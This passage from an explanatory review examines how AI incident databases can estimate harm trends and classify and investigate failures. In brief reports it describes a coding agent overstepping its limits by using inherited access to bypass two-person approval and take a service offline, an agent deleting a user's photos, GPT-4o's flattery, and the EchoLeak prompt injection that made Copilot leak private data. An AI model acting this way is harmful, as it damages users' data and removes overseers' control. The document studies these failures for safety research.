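Some of these assumptions have little effect on the ratio of harm to exposure. If the true figure were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, both would double and the ratio would stay the same. Errors in the number of users mostly cancel out too. The fall from 60% to 33% comes almost entirely from the assumed shares of harmful responses, so those deserve the closest look.

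They rest on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports tests on deliberately difficult conversations. In one test, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company warns that error rates in these tests "are not representative of average production traffic". It also counts as an error any response that falls short of its full guidelines, not only those that fail to discourage self-harm. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high.

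The trend is more reliable than the totals, but its size is uncertain. Clinicians who reviewed responses for OpenAI found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. The assumed shares fall much further, from 60% to 8%, a cut of 87%. An alternative estimate could assume that the share fell by 52% in October, that August and September lay between the old and new levels, and that use grew steadily through the year. Harm per exposure in 2025 would then be between 43% and 49%. The trend would still be classed as "mitigating", but the improvement would be only about half as large.

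### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues express their uncertainty as weights of 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". To get these weights, they gave each harm estimate an uncertainty factor of 2, meaning a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate, and each exposure estimate a factor of 1.5. A program then repeatedly drew random values for the four quantities and classified each draw.

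Under the paper's own formulas, the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation is about 82%, not 58.6%. About 82% of the draws come out as "mitigating" and 14% as "escalating". The method subtracts the second figure from the first to measure how clear the direction is. It then divides the resulting 68% between the two verdicts in proportion to their shares of the draws, which gives "mitigating" its 58.6%, and labels the rest "unclassifiable".

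The weights also depend on the uncertainty factors, which are rough judgements. Raising the factor for harm from 2 to 3 would lower the "mitigating" weight to about 39%. On the other hand, the program draws harm and exposure independently, although the analysts calculated one from the other. It therefore treats errors in the number of users as extra uncertainty, when they should largely cancel.

### Why some questions have no answer

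The method fails for two kinds of deliberate misuse that are often described in public debate as rising. One is AI-enabled attacks that cause data breaches at large financial companies. Verizon's annual reports show breaches at large financial organisations falling from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The direction of the trend is unclear because most of the sector's breaches have no recorded organisation size and Verizon's contributors change every year. No source separates attacks that used AI from other attacks.

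Exposure is even harder to measure, because it would have to include failed and undetected attacks, which rarely leave a public record. Mengesha and colleagues therefore do not estimate it.

The other question concerns Americans who lose money to investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The FBI first published a section on AI in its 2025 report, so there is no comparable earlier figure for complaints that mention AI. It is also unknown how many deepfake scams people encountered and ignored.

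The number of American adults who use the internet, about 249 million, would be a misleading denominator because it barely changes from year to year. If scammers sent twice as many fake videos and fooled twice as many people, harm per exposure would appear to double, even though each video was no more dangerous than before. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that exposure is growing faster than losses, which would make the trend "mitigating", but they don't base a classification on a guess.

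They also decline to estimate a rate for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, since nobody keeps a national count of the facial recognition searches that state and local police run. In each case, a regulator could ask for the missing number.

### An index of incidents and usage

Insurers face the same problem because they need to know whether each use of AI is becoming riskier. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built two indices for 2023 to 2025 that cover the most advanced general-purpose and generative AI.

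The incident index averages four series: AIID incidents, OpenAI's disclosures about harmful content, Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports, and lawsuits. The usage index averages five: Gemini users, ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Company spending counts double to balance the consumer figures. Each series starts at 1 in 2023 if it has data for that year.

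By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26:

3.77 / 19.26 ≈ 0.196

Incidents per unit of usage had therefore fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out each series in turn, then pairs of series, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. In the one exception, they left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, so the only incident data left were the companies' disclosures, which included very little for 2023.

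The 44 versions reuse the same nine series, so they are weaker evidence than 44 independent estimates would be. If most of those series share a bias, leaving out one or two won't reveal it. The ratio also fell much less in the only comparison within a single company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content-moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%.

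Trout and colleagues are frank about these problems and describe biases that pull in opposite directions:

| Series | What could make it grow too fast | What could make it grow too slowly |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incidents | More public attention to AI | Journalists lose interest as failures become routine |
| Company disclosures | Better detection, and counts of harm prevented | Narrower rules for what to report |
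| Lawsuits | Lawyers find new legal theories to test | Cases that settle before anyone sues |

The "too slowly" entries for disclosures and lawsuits are additions to Trout and colleagues' account. For the AIID, they suspect that growing underreporting far outweighs the effect of public attention. If they are right, the index overstates the improvement.

If harm per use stayed constant, the share of incidents that the sources record must have fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level, for example from 10% to 2%. That seems a large drop for two years, particularly since an AIID editor reports growing media scrutiny. But a smaller drop could still account for much of the apparent improvement.

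The denominator has problems too. Newer models generate far more text while reasoning, and Google runs AI on ordinary searches, so the amount processed can rise sharply without a matching rise in opportunities for harm. The index also gives every incident the same weight. Trout and colleagues believe that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If so, an insurer could lose more money even as incidents per use declined. They call their conclusion "directional but not definitive", and three yearly data points can't support a much stronger claim.

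### Do stable biases cancel out?

Researchers disagree about whether incident databases can support any claims about trends. Chen and colleagues, who studied the AIID's press coverage, warn that nobody can extrapolate the total number of incidents from it. Richards and colleagues describe the AIID's statistics as "heavily impacted by sampling bias". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* presents its own figures only as counts of reported incidents.

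Mengesha and colleagues accept that the databases miss most harm but argue that comparisons over time can still be valid, because stable biases cancel out. The equation supports this as long as the share of harms recorded stays the same. If a database records 2% of harms in both years, a doubling of harm doubles the count, and the analyst doesn't need to know that the figure is 2%.

A change in the share of harms that a database records can distort a trend, as an invented example shows. Suppose that use of a chatbot triples from one year to the next, while the share of uses that cause harm falls from 1% to 0.6%. In one scenario, the database records the same share of harms in both years. In the other, its editors start searching in more languages in the second year and record twice the share.

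| | Year 1 | Year 2, same reporting | Year 2, more reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 3 million | 3 million |
| Harms | 10,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Share recorded | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 360 | 720 |
| Recorded incidents per million uses | 200 | 120 | 240 |

With stable reporting, the recorded rate falls by 40%, as the true rate does. With the extra searches, it rises by 20%, and even an analyst who divided by exposure would conclude that the chatbot had become more dangerous. The recorded rate rises once the share of incidents recorded exceeds about 3.3%, so a seemingly small improvement in coverage is enough to reverse the trend.

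Data collection and news coverage do change over time. The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022 because of a problem with data collection, AIM switched to a new method in November 2024, and news attention per fatal air accident rose over two decades. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. It is safest to assume stability over short periods in which the sources, software and editorial rules all stayed the same, and even then the assumption needs evidence.

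### Comparing with a baseline

Researchers can also compare incidents with a baseline that the same change in reporting should affect. Suppose the invented database holds 500 records of other AI harms in the first year, and the true number of those harms doesn't change. The extra searches would double those records to 1,000. The ratio of chatbot incidents to other incidents would then rise from 200/500 to 720/1,000, a factor of 1.8, which matches the true growth in the chatbot's harms. The comparison removes the effect of the extra searches, but not the effect of increased use.

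The ratio works only if reporting changes equally for both groups. If journalists had become more interested only in chatbots, the other records would have stayed at 500 and the ratio would have risen 3.6-fold, twice the true increase.

Real baselines have the same difficulty. *Scheming in the wild* found that reported agent incidents rose 4.9-fold while general discussion of the subject rose much less, but it acknowledges that users may have become more likely to share good evidence. The OECD reports that AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share could fall because AI became safer, or because the press published more stories about product launches and investment. It is therefore a poor measure of risk, though it is good evidence against the claim that the press covers only AI's failures.

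MIT's tracker reports many of its trends as shares of each year's incidents. The share involving fraud and manipulation grew every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share from lack of capability or robustness declined. Using shares cancels out any change that affects all types of incident by the same proportion. But shares must add up to 100%, so a surge in fraud could shrink the capability and robustness share even if the number of those incidents grew. The tracker's makers advise readers to treat such patterns as indicative and to check them with further analysis.

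Statistical adjustment for media attention has a similar limit. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* adjusted the AIID's deepfake incidents for Google searches for "deepfake" and for the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the adjusted series, a lasting rise began in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The result held under many different settings. But a real increase in deepfakes would also make people search for the word, so the adjustment may remove some of that increase along with the effect of publicity. Popularity on GitHub is also a weak measure of how many people make deepfakes, since many would use a ready-made app.

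It would be better to measure the recorded share directly, by drawing a random sample of officially reported crashes from each year and checking how many are in the AIID. If the AIID had 10% of the 2024 crashes and 15% of the 2025 ones, better coverage would explain all of a 50% rise in its crash count. Where no official list exists, analysts can at least publish how much the recorded share would have to rise to explain the whole increase. The AIID's total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, so if the share of harms it records also rose by 55%, the number of harms didn't change.

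## What these datasets have taught about how AI systems fail

Researchers can learn a good deal from incident data without estimating a rate or a trend. Four other uses make different demands on the data:

| Use | What the data must contain | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a failure can happen | One well-documented case | The case is fake or misread |
| Build a classification | Cases that are as varied as possible | A whole kind of case never reaches the collection |
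| Compare cases | Similar cases with different outcomes | The outcome affects which cases the collection contains |
| Explain causes | Inside records, and similar cases without a failure | Both are usually missing |

A single case, even an unusual one, can disprove the claim that a safeguard always works. Wang and colleagues, who studied failures involving AI agents, describe such a case at Amazon. In December 2025, the company's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while working on a bug. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but this access let Kiro bypass that rule. It deleted and recreated an environment, which took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Similarly, if every test in a suite includes an attacker, a few failures without one are enough to show that the suite has a gap.

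### Early classifications of failures and privacy risks

In 2022, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued that debates about AI ethics often skip the basic question of whether the system works at all. They built a classification of failures from real cases, which Li and colleagues put at 283 incidents. It has four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims about what a system can do. The groups matter because the remedies differ. More training data may help a system that misreads road signs, but not one sold to identify criminals from their faces.

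The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the classification in its discussion of general-purpose AI. The report warns that some of these problems appear only in real use, so even informative tests can miss them. This is a good reason to study incidents as well as test results.

In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied what AI changes about privacy, using the 1,049 cases in AIAAIC as of August 2023. Two coders read the sources for all 364 cases with a privacy label, then removed 21 that did not involve AI and 33 without a privacy risk to users, leaving 310. They also checked a random 69 of the 685 cases without the label and added the 11 that had privacy risks, for a total of 321.

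To identify how AI had changed privacy risks, the researchers started with a classification that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006, before modern AI. For each incident, they decided whether AI had created a risk, made an existing one worse, or not meaningfully changed it. Deepfake pornography counts as a new form of exposure because AI makes it possible. Collecting face images to train facial recognition worsens an existing problem, surveillance. Of the 12 resulting categories, only the use of AI to infer traits such as sexual orientation from someone's physical appearance was entirely new.

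The older baseline is the best part of this design, because it separates what AI added from privacy problems that already existed. The 321 cases are less suitable for counting, because the collection is far from complete. If the rate in the sample of unlabelled cases held for all 685, about 109 involved privacy risks, and the study left out 98 of those. Lee and colleagues also sampled 50 AIID incidents that mentioned privacy. Thirty were relevant, and AIAAIC lacked 13 of them. But every extra case they checked, in either database, resembled one they already had, which suggests that the categories cover most privacy risks that reach the press.

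### From faulty systems to harmful use

In 2025, Li and colleagues adapted both classifications to generative AI. They divided the old category of implementation failures into three: made-up output, failures of common sense, and output that breaks the norms of its setting. They took their privacy harms from Lee and colleagues. In their 499 incidents, failures arose most often from how people used the systems:

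| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and testing | 118 | Made-up output (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer did not anticipate (6) |

The rows add up to more than 499 because one incident could involve several failures. When false citations reached a court, for example, the coders recorded both the made-up output and the lawyer's failure to check it, since the harm required both.

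Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not chosen to interact with the AI system. An earlier analysis of AI incidents of all kinds found the opposite. Li and colleagues' result follows partly from their definition of malicious use as using AI to help harm others, since the 198 incidents of malicious use must therefore have a victim other than the user.

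In 80 other incidents, someone used AI where people expected human work or expertise. The researchers also identified a harm they had not found in earlier classifications, in which AI-generated material overwhelms a space meant for human work. Several magazines received so many poor AI-written submissions that they closed their online submission portals.

When developers test the quality of a system's answers, they mainly protect its users. Made-up output was the most common cause of harm to people who interacted with a system, but more accurate answers would do little to protect someone whose face appears in a deepfake.

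### Failures between people and agents

Wang and colleagues focused on interactions between an agent and the people who use or encounter it. They retrieved 979 records and removed duplicates, then excluded 135 that did not concern an agent, 52 without an actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the problem arose outside these interactions, such as in a dispute over training data. This left 695 incidents.

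They define agents broadly enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. They classed autonomy as low if a person took part in each step (453 incidents) and high if the system worked on its own between a person's decisions (242). To identify types of failure, two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups more than 16 times. This produced 12 types, and an incident can involve more than one. When the two researchers independently labelled 139 incidents, their agreement (kappa) was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure types and 0.95 for autonomy.

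| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
| The user can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| The problem is visible, but too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| The user comes to depend on the agent | 49 | 5 |

All 12 types occurred at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. In one low-autonomy case, an Alexa device recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee without the couple noticing. In a high-autonomy case, a user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. In both cases the users could not see what the system was doing, but in the second the user had also handed over a whole series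 of actions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. If so, a better model may not prevent these failures. The incidents make this plausible but do not test it, because they involve different products, tasks and years. Testing it would require giving the same model the same task under several settings. All 12 types appear at both levels, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers built the categories from cases at both levels. They describe the result as a property of the classification rather than a claim about agents.

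Problems that became visible too late appear in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences, because the collection depends on which incidents became public. The definitions of autonomy also contribute to the gap, since a system that involves its user at every step gives that user more chances to stop it.

### How organisations and others respond

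*When AI Fails, What's Next?* examines what happened after incidents. It uses 9,705 articles, one for each entry from AIM, the AIID and AIAAIC. A language model found reported responses in 6,902 of them. After a formatting problem lost nine of these, the model classified the remaining 6,893.

The researchers began with an existing list of 23 safety measures that organisations can plan in advance. They added nine kinds of response, including switching off a feature, legal action, compensation and denial. At least one of the nine appeared in 77% to 81% of the classified entries, depending on the database. Investigations were the most common response overall. Denial and avoidance appeared in only 3% to 4% of entries, probably an undercount, because few articles are written when a company stays silent.

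Two people labelled 300 of the entries without seeing the model's choices. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.76, and their agreement with the model was 0.84 and 0.88. The people and the model had only the names of the categories, not the definitions, so these results show that they understood the names in much the same way, but not that the labels follow the definitions.

The study did not merge incidents that appear in more than one database. An incident in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discounted fare, for example, appears in all three. These duplicates could distort a combined figure, but not the shares within each database, which the researchers report separately. Suppose 1,000 ordinary incidents appear in one database each and 30% lead to a lawsuit, while 100 famous ones appear in all three and 90% lead to a lawsuit. The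 true share is 390 of 1,100, or 35%, but counting every database entry gives 570 of 1,300, or 44%.

The three databases also don't provide three independent confirmations of a result, because they include some of the same events. The nine added kinds make up 37% of the labels in both the AIID and AIAAIC and 42% in AIM, but some of that similarity comes from this overlap.

The Air Canada entries also show how much depends on the chosen article. In AIM's article, the airline promised to update the chatbot but did not grant the refund. AIAAIC's article reports that a tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, and the AIID's adds that the airline would comply. The study used the first article linked to each incident, and early articles often appear before a court or company has acted. An article can also cover several events. One AIID entry concerns ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian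 man had killed two of his sons. The model labelled it as a case in which someone restricted an AI system, but the restriction described in the article was Apple's suspension of a different product.

None of this shows whether the responses worked. Some were only announcements, and the researchers did not check whether anyone carried them out.

### Comparing incidents with and without a response

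In that study, 95% of the AIID's entries had a reported response. Richards and colleagues, using an earlier copy of the same database, found tagged responses in only 48 of 962 incidents, or 5%. Much of the gap comes from different definitions. The AIID's tag is meant for official statements by a system's developer or deployer, whereas the first study also counts lawsuits, police investigations and safety advice to users.

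Richards and colleagues accept that the AIID reveals little about technical faults, and instead study what companies, victims and lawmakers do after an incident. Their March 2025 copy of the database had 4,743 reports. They first categorised every incident by who suffered harm and whether the developer and deployer were known. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents with tagged responses. Finally, they grouped similar incidents and compared those that had a response with those that didn't.

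Members of the public suffered harm in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, with some overlap. "The public" here means people who could not reasonably avoid the system, such as pedestrians or travellers crossing a border.

In the few official, proactive responses, companies said they intended to improve, but Richards and colleagues found nothing about what the companies had learned or would do differently. One of these responses was a security company's report on a robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre.

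The researchers had expected a known company to make a response more likely, but the figures pointed the other way:

| Who was responsible | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| The same known organisation developed and deployed the system | 45% | 33% |
| Neither developer nor deployer known | 9.4% | 29% |

These shares imply that about 4% of the incidents in the first row had a tagged response, compared with about 15% in the second. But in the second row, where there was no known company to reply, editors had instead tagged the reactions of victims, campaigners and politicians. Timing may also have contributed to the gap. Editors began tagging in 2023, and although they tagged some older incidents, they may have been more thorough with new ones, which included many deepfakes.

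Individual cases are more informative than the percentages. In 2023, fake nude images of pupils circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Nobody knew who had made the tool or the images, and the police had no copies. Parents organised meetings, the school promised to raise awareness, and one pupil and her mother lobbied in Washington. Members of Congress then reintroduced a bill against such images. The incident has 21 tagged responses, enough to trace how pressure from families reached lawmakers. Richards and colleagues suggest that the lack of any legal remedy helped to mobilise people.

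The researchers also compared similar incidents directly. Microsoft answered the scandal over its chatbot Tay with a blog post, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an investigation within a month. This may mean organisations can demand more than individual users can. But the two cases differ in many other ways, and the researchers call their evidence tentative.

The comparison of Tesla crashes draws on a larger group of 41 incidents. Previous research had found that people tend to blame the driver after a crash involving automation. After crashes with parked emergency vehicles, however, journalists asked why Tesla was allowed to sell the system at all. Incidents that draw little reaction can also be informative. Richards and colleagues were concerned to find few responses when governments used AI in ways that harmed the public, even after wrongful arrests.

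### Why a biased sample can still support a comparison

The AIID's incidents are not representative, but a comparison can survive even severe bias if the response did not affect whether an incident entered the database. In this invented example, companies respond to 200 of 1,000 incidents that harm organisations and to 100 of 1,000 that harm users:

| What the database records | Organisations with a response | Users with a response |
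|---|---|---|
| Every incident | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Half of organisations' incidents, a tenth of users' | 100 of 500 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| A tenth of organisations' incidents; for users, 30% of those with a response and 5% of the rest | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 75 (40%) |

The database in the second row greatly over-represents organisations, but the two shares are still correct. In the last row, a company's response makes a user's case newsworthy, while organisations' cases get the same coverage with or without one, so the comparison points in the wrong direction. This could easily happen with real data, since an apology often leads to a second news story.

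The comparison also fails if the database misses some responses. One frequent contributor to the AIID told Richards and colleagues about ending searches for reports when new articles added nothing new or time ran out. So even if an incident has no tagged response, the company may have replied later, privately or in another language.

Even a correct comparison does not prove that one thing caused another. Incidents that harm organisations may also be more serious, more recent or easier to prove. Matching cases on these points would help, but with only 48 tagged incidents, few close matches remain. The method is best for suggesting explanations to check with more data.

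### Why causes usually stay out of reach

Richards and colleagues point to one study that explained an AI incident in depth. Carl Macrae examined the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian and identified 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural. Macrae could do this because public authorities had investigated the crash and published their findings.

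Most incidents have no such investigation, and the only explanation may come from an interested party. After a sepsis prediction system made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could adjust the model. Such adjustments might explain the errors, but nobody could confirm that without knowing the hospital's settings.

Failures with different causes can also look identical. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* repeats an example from Paeth and colleagues in which the same self-driving vehicle is involved in two accidents with similar injuries. Unexpected braking led to one accident, and a misidentified stop sign led to the other. A dataset that labels only the type of vehicle and injury would treat them as the same failure.

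The paper's example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without any action by the user. The public accounts don't make clear whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Engineers might need a different repair in each case.

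### What an investigator would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides possible causes into three groups. *System factors* come from an agent's development, such as its training data or the developer's standing instructions. *Contextual factors* come from the task, the tools and the information available at the time. *Cognitive errors* are observable mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, and the paper stresses that the term does not imply a human-like mind. To test these explanations, investigators would need several kinds of record:

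| Information | A question it could help answer |
|---|---|
| The user's request and any web pages or emails the agent read | Was the request ambiguous, or did an attacker insert instructions? |
| The developer's standing instructions | Did they encourage the behaviour? |
| The agent's written reasoning, responses and actions | At which step did it go wrong? |
| Logs from the software around the model | Did a filter fail, or did an error message never reach the model? |
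| The exact version, its training and recent changes | Did an update introduce the problem? |
| The tools' permissions, condition and errors | Did the agent have more access than it needed? |

Much of this is private, so the paper recommends that incident reports include redacted logs, the exact version and basic facts about the tools. Developers would keep the complete records and give them to investigators on request.

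Unless someone acts early, those records may be gone before a researcher hears of the case. The paper notes that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median delay of 117 days between a harm and its listed date, almost four times the default period. The paper suggests keeping records longer for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money.

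Even complete records may not show why an AI system failed. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to the system, but could say only that several changes that each seemed beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. So besides studying the records, investigators need to rerun the same version with the same settings and change one factor at a time.

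To learn what makes failure more likely, researchers also need cases without a failure. Suppose that in 80 of 100 failed sessions, the agent had permission to delete files. If agents also had that permission in 80% of successful sessions, these figures give no evidence that it made failure more likely. An incident dataset contains only failures, so it can't show whether the permission was more common in failed sessions than in successful ones.

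Reliability engineers collect data on both failures and operation without failure. In *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe research on California's driverless-car tests that uses records of *disengagements*, in which the car hands control back to the driver. The data include mileage and which company operated each car, so researchers can compare companies while accounting for how far their cars drove. Zheng and colleagues explain that in studies of how long a system runs before failing, even one that never failed during the test provides useful evidence.

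Developers could build similar data for agents by keeping a random sample of successful sessions alongside the failed ones. If agents with permission to delete files failed more often, the cause might still be something else, such as users giving those agents harder tasks. Investigators could test this by running the same tasks with and without the permission.
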